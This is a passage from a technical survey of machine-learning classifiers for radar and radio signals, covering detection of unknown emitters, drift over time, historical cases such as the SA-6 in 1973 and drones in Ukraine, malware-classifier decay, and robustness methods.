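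The maximum logit did better on noisy pulses and reconstruction did better on clean ones, rejecting 80 per cent or more of the unknown pulses at 5 decibels. Reconstruction had an advantage because the researchers set a separate threshold for each noise level. This requires the receiver to estimate the noise from a stretch of recording without a pulse, which was easy in the simulation but may be difficult in a crowded band.

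The study also found that a network that reconstructs pulses more accurately can be worse at detecting unknown ones. U-Net, a widely used design, has connections that carry fine detail around the compression stage. It restored known pulses more accurately than the researchers' own network, but it also restored unknown ones well. When there were ten known kinds of pulse and accuracy on them was 80 per cent, U-Net rejected 33 per cent of the unknown pulses, compared with 68 per cent for the researchers' network.

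### Unknown radars that resemble known ones

Modern radars complicate the task because a single radar can transmit many waveforms. Lecture slides from the German research organisation Fraunhofer (2020) describe multifunction radars that perform several tasks in parallel, switch quickly between them and choose waveform parameters to suit the situation. Such radars no longer have fixed modes that a threat library can list. One response is to model the order in which a radar sends its waveforms, treating the sequence like a language.

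Charlish and Apfeld (2021), in *Recognition of Unknown Radar Emitters With Machine Learning*, tested six approaches of this kind in ten scenarios with different mixtures of known and unknown radars. Their model of a radar's emissions has several levels, much as letters form words and words form sentences. Some of the approaches use Markov chains, which predict each symbol from the one before it:

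P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁) · … · P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Others use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which can also draw on symbols from much earlier in the sequence.

Such a model can reveal an unknown radar. Suppose a known radar follows waveform A with B nine times in ten and with another A otherwise, and always follows B with A. Starting from A, the sequence ABABA has a probability of 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The sequence AAAAA has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, so a recording of it probably came from a different radar. A sequence containing a new waveform C has a probability of zero, although a practical model would allow for reception errors. But a radar that follows A with B eight times in ten would be hard to distinguish from the known one without a long recording.

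Charlish and Apfeld found the same pattern. Their methods reliably recognised unknown radars that used none of the known waveforms, even after the researchers had corrupted the data, but unknown radars more similar to known ones were harder to detect. This is a serious limitation for military use because a new version of an existing radar may keep many of its predecessor's waveforms.

High accuracy on known radars is weak evidence that a classifier can detect unknown ones. *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning* (Scholl, 2025) reports 97 per cent accuracy on 50 radars and also investigates two techniques for detecting unknown ones. The 97 per cent figure covers only the known radars. Mohammed, Li and colleagues measured both abilities in a study of individual transmitters, using Wi-Fi signals and public recordings. Their system labelled 89.9 per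 cent of signals correctly when all the devices were known. When a large share of the devices in the test were new, it detected 64.0 per cent of the unknown ones.

### Detectors tuned on the unknowns they face

Examples of unknown signals make it easier to choose a threshold, but testing on those same examples will overstate performance. Wei and colleagues, of Idaho National Laboratory and the University at Albany, avoided the most obvious form of this mistake. They trained a classifier on simulated Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and LTE mobile-phone signals, used Zigbee signals to set the threshold, and kept a fifth type for the test. This was the direct-sequence signal of the older 802.11b Wi-Fi standard, which spreads each bit over a wider band with a fixed code.

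Their design addresses missing features. In a preliminary experiment, they trained one network on a signal's samples over time and another on its frequency spectrum. The spectrum worked better for distinguishing Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and LTE, while the time samples worked well for Zigbee, 802.11b and LTE. The known classes thus affect which properties of a signal are useful to learn, and an unknown signal may differ from those classes only in other properties. The final system therefore combines both networks and penalises them during training for producing similar features. A new signal might resemble a known class in one representation but is less likely to resemble it in both.

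The system averages the two networks' logits and uses the largest average as S(x). To set the threshold, the team maximised Youden's index,

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the shares of the two groups, here known and unknown signals, that the system assigns correctly. The best threshold gave J = 0.83, which means that the two shares averaged 91 per cent. On a test that included the 802.11b signals, the penalty improved the F1 score by 10 per cent. The combined system also scored 20 per cent higher than the spectrum alone and 30 per cent higher than the time samples alone. It rejected most unknown signals but also some known ones, especially in heavy noise.

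Part of the 10 per cent gain may come from where the threshold happened to fall rather than from the penalty. Across all possible thresholds, the systems with and without the penalty had nearly the same trade-off between missed and false detections.

Testing on a single class also gives little support for a claim about unknown signals in general. Zigbee and 802.11b both spread their data with fixed codes, so the signal used to set the threshold had something in common with the test signal. A very different waveform might have needed another threshold. All the signals were simulated, with noise as the only disturbance. The team plans to use more varied signals and over-the-air recordings in later work.

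Design choices can also tune a classifier to the unknown classes used to test it. The Xidian researchers set their thresholds without any unknown pulses, but they compared six reconstruction networks on the same withheld modulations. A developer who picks the best network from such a comparison has fitted the design to those modulations, and needs another set of withheld classes to measure how well it works on other unknown signals.

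### When unknown signals are detectable at all

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any training procedure can be guaranteed to succeed at OOD detection. Their paper extends one from 2022 (this is not the group that studied importance weighting). They call OOD detection learnable if some procedure, given only examples of known classes, converges to the best achievable error as the number of examples grows. The procedure must do so for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration, with the same guaranteed rate of improvement for all of them.

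Without restrictions on those combinations, they prove that this is impossible. The main obstacle is overlap between known and unknown signals. Suppose that a known radar's pulse interval is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.0 and 1.2 milliseconds. In one possible war, an unknown radar uses intervals between 1.1 and 1.2. In another, it uses 2.0. Give equal weight to errors on the known and the unknown radar:

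- In the first war, the best rule rejects everything from 1.1 to 1.2. It loses half the known radar's pulses, for an error of 25 per cent, whereas accepting that range would miss every unknown pulse, for an error of 50 per cent.
- In the second war, the best rule accepts the whole range from 1.0 to 1.2 and makes no errors.

The training data are identical in both cases, so the procedure must produce the same rule for both. Whichever rule that is, it will be 25 points worse than the best rule in one of the wars. Rejecting half the pulses in the disputed range at random would be 12.5 points worse than the best rule in each. More recordings of the known radar cannot help, because they contain no information about the unknown one.

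Removing the overlap is not always enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital recordings formally meet this condition, but a recording of 8,192 I/Q pairs with 16 bits per number can take 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ different values, so the guarantee is of little help in estimating how many training examples an engineer would need.

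Their theory also has positive results. It supports detecting unknown images when they differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style, which matches experience with radars that use entirely new waveforms. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different designs.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results highly pessimistic given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. However, a guarantee that enough data will eventually suffice is of limited use to a military buyer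 if nobody can say in advance how much a given threat requires.

### A new class or new conditions?

A detector may also react to a known emitter whose recording conditions have changed. Liu and colleagues studied this case in radio fingerprinting by training six kinds of network on each of five data sets. Every device in their tests was also in the training data, so a correct label always existed, but the distance, day or location was new. Accuracy fell by 38.7 percentage points on average, though by only about 5 points on the NetSTAR data set.

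The largest drop was on ORACLE, a set of recordings of 12 radios. The networks were trained on recordings from four distances and tested on recordings from four others, all within the range of the training distances. Five of the six networks had an accuracy between 9 and 12 per cent, where guessing would give 8.3 per cent. Of the answers with a softmax probability of at least 0.9, 83.9 per cent were wrong.

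The *TrustAgent-RFF* system tries to filter out such answers without changing the classifier. It runs up to four checks on each recording:

- It makes 20 slightly altered copies, for instance with added noise or a rotated phase, and counts how often the label stays the same.
- It measures the distance to the predicted device's prototype.
- It uses a second network, trained to recognise recording conditions rather than devices, to compare the conditions with those in the training data.
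- It compares simple signal statistics, such as power and I/Q balance, with their usual values.

A formula fitted on data from the training conditions combines the results into a trust score, and the system accepts the answer, rejects it or defers the decision. A small language model chooses which check to run next. It cannot have had much influence on the results below, because the system runs all four checks on every answer whose probability is at least 0.8. The table covers answers whose probability is at least 0.9, and its figures are percentages.

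| Data set | New condition | Wrong before filtering | Share accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | Location | 13.7 | 20.3 | 3.7 |
| LoRa | Day | 51.9 | 99.3 | 50.4 |
| NetSTAR | Day | 3.0 | 98.1 | 2.6 |
| ORACLE | Distance | 83.9 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| WiSig | Day | 45.4 | 28.4 | 22.2 |

Liu and colleagues summarise this as a fall in the error rate from 39.6 to 32.4 per cent, but those figures are plain averages over five very different data sets. The filter halved the error rate on WiSig and did almost nothing on LoRa and ORACLE, where it was most needed. They describe the improvement as strongest on ORACLE, but the change there was only 0.7 points. The filter succeeded on Bluetooth, but the system held back about 80 of every 100 confident answers, and about 67 of those 80 were correct.

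One reason for the failures is that a changed recording can fall well inside the wrong device's region. Small alterations then do not change the label, so the first check supports the wrong answer. Another reason is that the developers could calibrate the trust score only on the conditions they already had. The experiment included no new devices, so it does not test whether the four checks could tell a new device from a known one in new conditions.

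A signal from an unseen class calls for a different response than a known radar recorded in new conditions. If the class is unseen, analysts need to record the signal, work out what sent it and create a new label, and the crew should meanwhile treat its identity as unknown. If a known radar has been recorded in new conditions, the existing label is still correct, and a new library entry would give one radar two names. Developers instead need more recordings of known emitters in those conditions, or technicians need to check the receiver.

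One low score is not enough to tell these cases apart, but scores from other emitters may help. If scores fall for many emitters at once just after a receiver is replaced, the receiver is the likely cause. If one group of pulses scores low while familiar transmitters on the same receiver score normally, a new class is more likely. The crew could use friendly or civilian transmitters as references, since it can confirm their identity by other means. This comparison can still mislead, because a reflection from a hillside may distort one radar's signal and leave the rest unaffected.

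Whether a signal belongs to an unseen class depends on what the classifier's labels mean. Suppose a known radar switches to a reserve mode with a new modulation. A modulation classifier should reject the signal, because that modulation was not among its training classes. If the classifier instead identifies radar models, the signal is an unfamiliar form of a known class, and ideally the classifier would still name the radar.

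## Threats that change over time

A radar's signal changes instantly when its crew switches to a reserve mode. Other signals change over months, as oscillators age or one kind of drone replaces another. Drift is distribution shift over time. Because of it, a classifier that passed its tests in spring may be failing by autumn, even though nobody has altered it. How badly it fails depends largely on whether someone is choosing how the signals change.

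### Natural drift and change chosen by an opponent

Natural drift has causes unrelated to the classifier. For example, temperature changes shift a transmitter's frequency, trees lose their leaves, and phone companies put up new masts. Only some of these changes raise the error rate.

An opponent can pick the change that hurts most. Suppose that a radar's signal could change in three ways, which would give the classifier an error rate of 5, 10 or 60 per cent. If chance decides and the three are equally likely, the expected error is 25 per cent. If the opponent knows which change works best, it is 60 per cent. Writing Q for the set of possible changes and R_q(f) for the expected error of classifier f after change q,

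natural drift: average of R_q(f) over Q  
opposed drift: maximum of R_q(f) over Q

Errors can rise even if the attacker knows nothing about the classifier. Suppose defenders detect 90 per cent of one kind of drone and 40 per cent of another, and the attacker launches 100 of each. Ten of the first kind and 60 of the second get through undetected. If the attacker builds the next wave in the proportions that got through, 86 per cent of it will be the second kind, and the overall detection rate will drop from 65 to 47 per cent.

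Physics and cost limit this tendency. A radar has to transmit a signal that can measure range, and the change that would most confuse a classifier may be too expensive or make the weapon less effective. An opponent may also be trying to defeat some other part of the defence, and any effect on the classifier is then accidental and could make classification easier or harder.

### Modes withheld until war

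Militaries can prepare such a change years ahead and keep it hidden. Under the official US definition, a wartime reserve mode is a feature or procedure of a military system that helps its owner if enemy commanders don't know of it, or misunderstand it, before its first use. Commanders who learned of it earlier could exploit or neutralise it. The definition covers threat-recognition systems as well as sensors, radios and weapons, so a military may also hold back settings of its own classifiers.

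More peacetime recordings do not help a classifier recognize a mode that the radar's crew has never transmitted, although spies or captured equipment may reveal it. A classifier can also fail on a mode that the receiver has recorded, perhaps during a trial, if analysts misunderstood the mode's purpose and the classifier was trained on their incorrect label.

Once a military uses a reserve mode, enemy receivers can record it, so the advantage lasts roughly as long as the enemy takes to update its equipment.

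### The SA-6 missile in 1973

The war that Egypt and Syria began against Israel in October 1973 shows how long such an update can take. The SA-6, a mobile, radar-guided Soviet missile, had not been used in combat before the war. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), Egypt and Syria had acquired 25 battalions of it in 1972 and 1973. Israel had spent years developing electronic countermeasures against the older SA-2 and SA-3, so those missiles posed little threat, but it had no countermeasures against the SA-6.

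There is better evidence that Israel had too few radar warning receivers than that its receivers missed the new radar, as accounts of the war often suggest. *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the United States Air Force* (Doyle, 2019) reports that an American team that visited Israel just after the war counted only 30 receivers for the prewar fleet of A-4 Skyhawks. Israel had 230 Skyhawks on the second day of the war, so about seven in eight had no receiver. An unverified post on the flight-simulation site SimHQ claims that the SA-6 radar's signals lay outside the band that one Israeli receiver, the ALR-36, was built to pick up. If that is true, a better threat library would not have helped the ALR-36, because it would have had no signal to compare with the library.

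On 7 October, Israel lost 17 Skyhawks and F-4 Phantoms in 465 sorties, or 3.7 per cent. From 15 to 19 October, it lost 11 in 1,837, or 0.6 per cent. Doyle attributes the drop to new tactics and to the destruction or withdrawal of Egyptian missile sites, some of which Israeli tanks had overrun, rather than to a rapid technical fix. On 17 October, Israel lost no Skyhawks in 155 sorties on the Egyptian front, but lost two in nine sorties on the Syrian front, where the air defences were still largely intact. Nine sorties are too few to establish a rate, but the contrast fits Doyle's explanation.

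The electronic response took longer than the 19-day war. In November, Israel's chief of staff told visiting American congressmen that there was "no good answer now to the SA-6". In March 1974, the US Defense Department was still asking Congress for money to fit more warning receivers to its own aircraft, and for $75 million to buy and modify jamming pods. Meanwhile, Israeli crews improvised. The magazine Army Aviation reported that observers in helicopters watched for missile launches and warned the attacking aircraft. The same report says the SA-6 shot down 30 aircraft in a day over Syria, which is hard to reconcile with Doyle's figures, so its details may be unreliable.

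After the SA-2 missile appeared in North Vietnam, the US Air Force set up a working group in August 1965. The group recommended warning receivers and equipment for locating missile radars, among other measures. About four months later, on 22 December, a specially modified aircraft made the first confirmed kill of an SA-2 site. North Vietnam fired about 20 missiles for each aircraft it shot down early in the war, and about 100 by the end.

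With years of warning, a navy can adapt to a new threat, as Israel's did between 1967 and 1973. In 1967, Egyptian boats fired four Styx missiles at an Israeli destroyer, and three hit and sank it. Over the next six years, Israel designed a class of small boats around that threat and gave each a receiver that could detect the Styx search radar. In 1973, Arab crews fired about 50 Styx missiles at these boats and none hit. The CIA credits the boats' countermeasures, tactics and agility, though the Arab crews also made hits less likely by firing from maximum range.

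The SA-6's effect on the war is easy to overstate. The CIA found that Israeli loss rates were lower than in 1967 and that electronic warfare "made no major difference" to the outcome. Arab air defences did more by disrupting Israeli attacks than by shooting aircraft down. The SA-6 also contributed indirectly to losses, since many of the aircraft shot down by guns had been flying low to avoid missiles.

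### Drones over Ukraine

Threats have changed faster in the war in Ukraine. For three years, most long-range attack drones were Shaheds, which are propeller-driven and fly at about 185 kilometres per hour. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* describes how Russia turned to jet engines as Ukraine got better at shooting down the propeller drones. Ukrainian air defences recorded about 180 jet-powered drones in 2025. There were roughly 1,500 in July 2026 and more than 2,500 in the first 30 days of August. The first figure comes from a colonel at a state research institute and the other two from an informal presidential adviser, who may have counted differently. But even a large discrepancy would be small compared with the increase from about 15 a month to more than 2,500.

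The jet-powered drones cause the most trouble for Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones, which have to chase a target and ram it. Ukraine's surface-to-air missile systems already handle cruise missiles, which fly in a similar way, although President Zelenskyy called the jets the hardest drones to intercept. Russia seems to have chosen speed to defeat the interceptors, so any difficulty for classifiers would be a side effect. Euromaidan Press does not report that any classifier failed to recognise the jets.

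Classifiers that work by sound can be expected to have some difficulty with jet-powered drones. A jet engine sounds different from a piston engine with a propeller, and the drone's higher speed changes the sound further. When a drone flies straight at a microphone at 185 kilometres per hour, the Doppler effect raises its pitch by about 18 per cent. At 600 kilometres per hour, the pitch nearly doubles. The training data for a network trained only on propeller drones would include neither change, but a network also trained on cruise missiles might still work.

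A correct label can also come too late to be useful if the target is fast. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian FENEK Acoustic Systems Now Capable of Detecting Cruise Missiles* describes a network of microphone arrays. Each array finds a target's direction from the tiny delays between its microphones, and the network combines several directions to find the position. The manufacturer claims a range of up to 3 kilometres for Shahed-type drones and 5 kilometres for cruise missiles. If the system could also hear a jet drone 5 kilometres away, a drone approaching at 600 kilometres per hour would cover that distance in 30 seconds. Its sound would take almost 15 seconds to arrive, so the drone would have flown nearly half the way before the system could start to classify it.

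Russia and Ukraine have also started using drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them as they fly. Militarnyi notes that these drones emit no radio signals, so radio receivers cannot detect them. Unlike in a misclassification, a radio classifier receives no signal from these drones, so it produces no label or confidence value, and methods for rejecting unfamiliar signals have no input.

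A classifier's measured accuracy may stay the same even as it misses more threats. Suppose that a radio system detects and correctly identifies 95 per cent of radio-controlled drones. If 40 per cent of all drones switch to fibre-optic control, which emits no radio signal, the system will catch only 57 per cent of the total, but its accuracy on the signals it receives will not change. Operators could mistake the drop in control signals for a drop in drone activity. Only a different kind of sensor, such as a microphone, radar or camera, can reveal what the radio receiver has missed.

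The older types are still in use alongside the new ones. Jet engines are expensive and burn far more fuel, so propeller drones remain useful for mass attacks, and radio-controlled drones are still flown as well as fibre-optic ones. Developers who retrain a classifier for the new drones therefore have to make sure it still recognises the old ones.

### How quickly malware classifiers decay

Public data on military classifiers are too sparse to show how accuracy falls from month to month. Drift caused by an adversary is better measured in malicious software. Its developers keep changing it to avoid detection, and researchers have archives of dated examples. Malware classifiers analyze programs instead of signals, but the statistical problem is the same.

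Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, assembled 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious. They tested two well-known classifiers. DREBIN looks for thousands of separate features in an app's code, while MaMaDroid models which functions tend to call which others. The score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real, P, with the share of malware detected, D:

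F1 = 2PD / (P + D)

The table gives F1 for four ways of choosing the training and test apps, with 10 per cent malware in both.

| Choice of apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

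Only the last row resembles real use. An F1 of 0.58 could mean that a classifier finds 58 per cent of the malware and 58 per cent of its alarms are real. Classifiers score much higher on the random split because malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split puts at least one member of almost every family in the training set. In real use, new families appear after training. Mixing radio recordings from different days hid the effect of a new day in the same way.

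The third row includes a shortcut. If the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, a classifier can separate them by age, for example by checking whether an app uses a recently introduced Android function.

A high proportion of malware in the data can hide the decay. When malware made up 90 per cent of both training and test apps, DREBIN scored 0.98 on the random split and 0.94 on later apps, and MaMaDroid scored 0.97 and 0.96. These scores are not good evidence of stability, because a program that labelled every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test. Nine in ten of its alarms would be correct, and it would miss no malware. At 10 per cent malware, the same program would score 0.18.

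The fall from 0.91 to 0.58 reflects both drift and a smaller training set. A random split lets the classifier train on apps from all three years, whereas the realistic test limits it to one, which would lower the score even if nothing had changed. The experiment also does not separate opposed drift from natural drift. Harmless apps change too as Android does, which may cause more false alarms. However, Pendlebury and colleagues left out the apps on which antivirus programs disagreed, about 13 per cent of the archive they drew from, and this probably made their test easier than real use.

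To compare how classifiers age, they proposed a measure called AUT, the area under the curve of a score over time. With scores f(1) to f(N) for N successive periods,

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ ½ [ f(k) + f(k + 1) ], summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, and so do three scores of 0.7. The first classifier is getting worse and the second is not, so a buyer also needs to see the curve of monthly scores.

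*TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to radar, because a malware author can release a new version within hours, while a new radar takes years to build. A radar with software-defined waveforms lies somewhere in between, because its operators can change the signal without changing the hardware.

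### Detecting drift and waiting for labels

A drift detector is a program that watches a classifier in use and raises an alarm when something seems to have changed. One kind tracks the error rate. Let p be the error rate measured before fielding and n the number of recent signals whose true labels are known. A common rule raises the alarm when the recent error rate exceeds

p + 3 √( p(1 − p) / n )

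With p at 2 per cent and n at 500, the limit is 3.9 per cent, or 20 errors where 10 would be normal.

A rare new mode can stay below this limit for a long time. If it makes up 1 per cent of signals and the classifier gets all of that 1 per cent wrong, the error rate rises from 2 to 2.98 per cent. Analysts would have to label about 1,800 signals before the chance of an alarm reached 50 per cent. At 50 labels a day, that takes about 37 days.

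Labels may also arrive late. For Android apps, Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize, and they ended their dataset in 2016 partly for that reason. A military may learn what a signal was only after a missile has been fired or a radar captured, or after people have listened through the recordings, as Zvook's developers did. People also tend to investigate alarms, so signals that raise no alarm are less likely to be labeled. If the classifier classifies a new threat as harmless, nobody may check the recording, and the measured error rate stays low.

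The other kind of detector needs no labels. It compares the distribution of some quantity, such as the classifier's top score, in recent recordings with its distribution in a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of | F_ref(s) − F_now(s) |

F(s) is the share of recordings that score s or less. With n recordings in each set, a gap larger than about 1.36 √(2/n) would occur by chance in 5 per cent of comparisons. For 1,000 recordings in each set, the limit is 0.061.

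This test can run within minutes, but it is also poor at detecting rare threats. If a new mode makes up 1 per cent of signals, it can shift the true distribution by at most 0.01, and a gap of that size exceeds the test's limit only when each set has about 37,000 recordings. A receiver may collect that many pulses quickly, but the formula assumes independent recordings, and pulses from the same radar resemble one another. Testing each group of similar pulses separately would make a new mode easier to detect.

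Detectors that don't use labels also raise alarms for harmless changes, such as a new antenna that shifts every score without causing an error. Even when nothing changes, a test run once a day at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm every 20 days on average. If a new threat produces the same scores as an existing class, the score distribution does not change.

Neither kind of detector can warn of a reserve mode before its first use.

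### How long a classifier is out of date

A simple calculation shows why the speed of updates matters. Suppose that threats change every T days and that an update reaches all receivers L days after each change. Then

share of time out of date = L / T, or 1 if L is larger than T

If threats change every 60 days and each update takes 45 days, the classifier is out of date 75 per cent of the time.

These figures are illustrative. The result assumes that changes come at regular intervals and that work on each update begins on the day of the change. It also assumes that the 45 days cover collecting and labelling data, retraining, retesting and distribution, and that each update then works perfectly until the next change.

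The assumption about the starting date is the most optimistic. If developers must first wait 37 days for an error-based alarm, as in the example above, the total delay is 82 days. The threat then changes again before the update arrives, so the classifier is never current. The four months the US Air Force needed in 1965 would have the same effect, although that response involved new hardware as well as new data.

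Regular intervals, by contrast, are a pessimistic assumption. If changes occur at random but still average one every 60 days, some of them fall close together and their periods of delay overlap. Provided that developers can work on several updates at once, the share becomes

1 − exp(−L / T)

which is 53 per cent instead of 75.

A classifier can also be useful while it is out of date. Suppose that a current classifier is right about 95 per cent of signals, and that each change affects 10 per cent of signals, all of which it then gets wrong. Its accuracy while out of date is 85.5 per cent, and its average over the whole 60 days is about 88 per cent. Whether that is tolerable depends on which signals are affected. The average matters little if they come from the missile radar that is most dangerous to the aircraft.

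Because only the ratio L/T matters, developers can either shorten the update time or make updates necessary less often. Halving the update time to 22.5 days lowers the share to 37.5 per cent. A classifier that withstands every second change would achieve the same, because it would need an update only every 120 days.

The model also assumes that the opponent changes signals on a fixed schedule. An opponent who can tell when a signal has stopped working may instead change it in response. If the change comes r days after each update, the classifier is out of date for a share L / (L + r) of the time. With L at 45 and r at 15, this is again 75 per cent. But cutting the update time L to 20 days lowers the share only to 57 per cent, compared with 33 per cent against an opponent who changes every 60 days regardless.

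## Methods that make classifiers more robust

A classifier that withstands more changes needs fewer updates. Methods for building one differ mainly in what data they need from the new conditions. Some need none, others need unlabelled recordings or a few labelled ones, and some keep learning while the classifier is in use. Methods that need more data can usually correct more kinds of shift, but they can't be used until someone has collected that data.

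### Simulating other channels

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the recordings. For a radio signal, a program can pass each recording x through a randomly simulated channel and keep the original label:

x′(t) = h′(t) ∗ x(t) + n′(t)

Here h′ is the simulated propagation path and n′ is added noise. Unlike importance weighting, augmentation can fill gaps in the training data.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, applied data augmentation to packets from ten LoRa devices. They recorded the training packets half a metre from the receiver, where echoes and noise were weak. During training, a program repeatedly gave each packet a new random channel, with echoes spread over 5 to 300 nanoseconds, a Doppler frequency of up to 5 hertz and a signal-to-noise ratio between 10 and 40 decibels.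 Accuracy was above 93 per cent at six fixed positions, some without a line of sight, and 91.2 per cent in the hardest test, in which a person walked around with the devices. The paper compared different forms of input and training losses but did not vary the augmentation, so the augmentation's contribution is unknown.

LoRa also makes the task easier than radar does. A LoRa signal is only 125 kilohertz wide, and across that band the phase of an echo delayed by 300 nanoseconds changes by just 13.5 degrees relative to the direct signal. Across the 40-megahertz sweep of the *BladeSEI* pulse, the phase changes by 12 full cycles, which distorts the pulse much more. The simulated ranges of delay and Doppler shift suit a building but are too small for a battlefield. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second towards a 10 GHz radar receives the radar's signal with a Doppler shift of about 8,300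 hertz, and an echo that travels 3 kilometres farther than the direct signal arrives 10,000 nanoseconds later. A developer can widen the ranges, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no simulation covers every channel a classifier will encounter.

Augmentation can also destroy the information a task depends on. *IQFM A Wireless Foundational Model for I/Q Streams in AI-Native 6G* (2025) compared several alterations on two tasks, recognising the modulation and finding the direction a signal came from. With the smallest set of labelled examples, random time shifts combined with masking gave 73.6 per cent accuracy on direction but 24.3 per cent on modulation. The same time shifts combined with dropping, a different kind of deletion, gave 5.2 per cent on direction and 99.7 per cent on modulation. Similarly, in fingerprinting, random frequency offsets in training would stop a network from relying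 on an oscillator's frequency, which drifts, but that frequency is also a real difference between transmitters.

Augmentation addresses only the covariate shift that developers know how to simulate. It does not give the classifier a label for an unseen class, and it cannot correct for concept shift, because every altered copy of a training example keeps its original label.

### Cancelling the channel and the receiver

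Developers can also remove an unwanted influence by calculation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Division-based Receiver-agnostic RFF Identification in WiFi Systems*, use the fact that some Wi-Fi frames contain two known sequences, a and b, sent microseconds apart. In the frequency domain, convolution becomes multiplication, so the channel H and receiver j's distortion Gⱼ multiply both sequences. Dividing one by the other cancels them:

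Yₐ / Y_b = (H Gⱼ Fᵢₐ Xₐ) / (H Gⱼ Fᵢ_b X_b) = (Xₐ / X_b) · (Fᵢₐ / Fᵢ_b)

Y is the recorded spectrum, X is the known sequence and Fᵢ is the distortion from transmitter i. The ratio Xₐ / X_b is the same for every device, so only the transmitter's distortion distinguishes the results. Yang and colleagues have to assume that a receiver distorts both sequences alike while a transmitter distorts them differently. This assumption is not obviously true, because transmitters and receivers both contain filters and mixers.

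Researchers trained a classifier on signals from ten commercial Wi-Fi devices using one receiver, then tested it using another. Accuracy reached 94.9 per cent in places with echoes and was 2 to 38 percentage points higher than with an earlier division method, but it still fell when the receiver changed.

One method for cable connections divides each device's signal by that of a reference device recorded on the same receiver. Its best accuracy on a changed receiver was 98.5 per cent. With one reference device and one training receiver, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent on every test receiver, but two other reference devices gave low accuracy in some cases.

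Division may also remove part of the fingerprint. Ma and colleagues found that an ordinary spectrogram worked better than an input based on a similar division. They took the logarithm of the spectrogram, which turns the product of transmitter, channel and receiver effects into a sum, and left the network to separate the terms.

Cancellation works only for distortions that multiply the spectrum, and the amplifier in a cheap receiver can distort a signal in other ways. In *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct for this through calibration, recording one transmitter with both the old and the new receiver and then training a small network to convert the new receiver's recordings into what the old one would have recorded. Accuracy was above 90 per cent when the signal was about 250 times as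 powerful as the noise, but all twelve transmitters and three receivers were simulated. The method also requires the old receiver to still be working.

These methods can correct for a new channel or receiver without any labelled recordings from it. They are harder to apply to hostile radars, which have no published sequence. If a radar's crew changes the waveform, X changes too, and dividing by the old sequence no longer isolates the hardware.

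### Training on several domains

Domain generalisation trains a classifier on data from several domains, such as several receivers, to help it work on a domain that is not in the training data. Most methods add a penalty to the training loss, which may, for example, penalise features that reveal which receiver made the recording.

It is uncertain how much these penalties help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven data sets under the same conditions. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, matched the best published results when they implemented it carefully. They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. A developer who tunes the settings on the supposedly unseen domain uses information that would be unavailable in practice.

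One explanation, from *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), is that the penalty competes with the ordinary loss, so the network may fit its training domains less well and lose accuracy everywhere. The paper proposes reducing the penalty as far as possible while keeping the ordinary loss at its minimum, and reports results that support the explanation.

*Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct test on radio receivers, using recordings of six Wi-Fi transmitters from an indoor testbed. It compares ordinary training with DANN, in which a second network is trained to identify the receiver from the features and the first is trained to prevent this. The paper's own method, DRIFT, adds further penalties. It splits the features into two halves, trains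 one to identify the transmitter and the other to identify the receiver, and pushes the halves apart. The table gives mean accuracy on unseen receivers in per cent, where guessing would score 17.

| Training receivers | Ordinary training | DANN | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5 | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| 3 | 68.1 | 58.7 | 73.5 |
| 4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 80.8 |

Ordinary training beat DANN in most of the combinations tested, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result would suggest. DRIFT beat ordinary training in every combination, by 0.9 to 9.1 points. Going from two receivers to five raised the accuracy of ordinary training by almost 18 points, about twice DRIFT's largest gain. Part of that increase may come from the larger training set, since each receiver added 4,800 recordings. Even so, a developer with a limited budget should probably buy more receivers before trying a more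 elaborate loss function.

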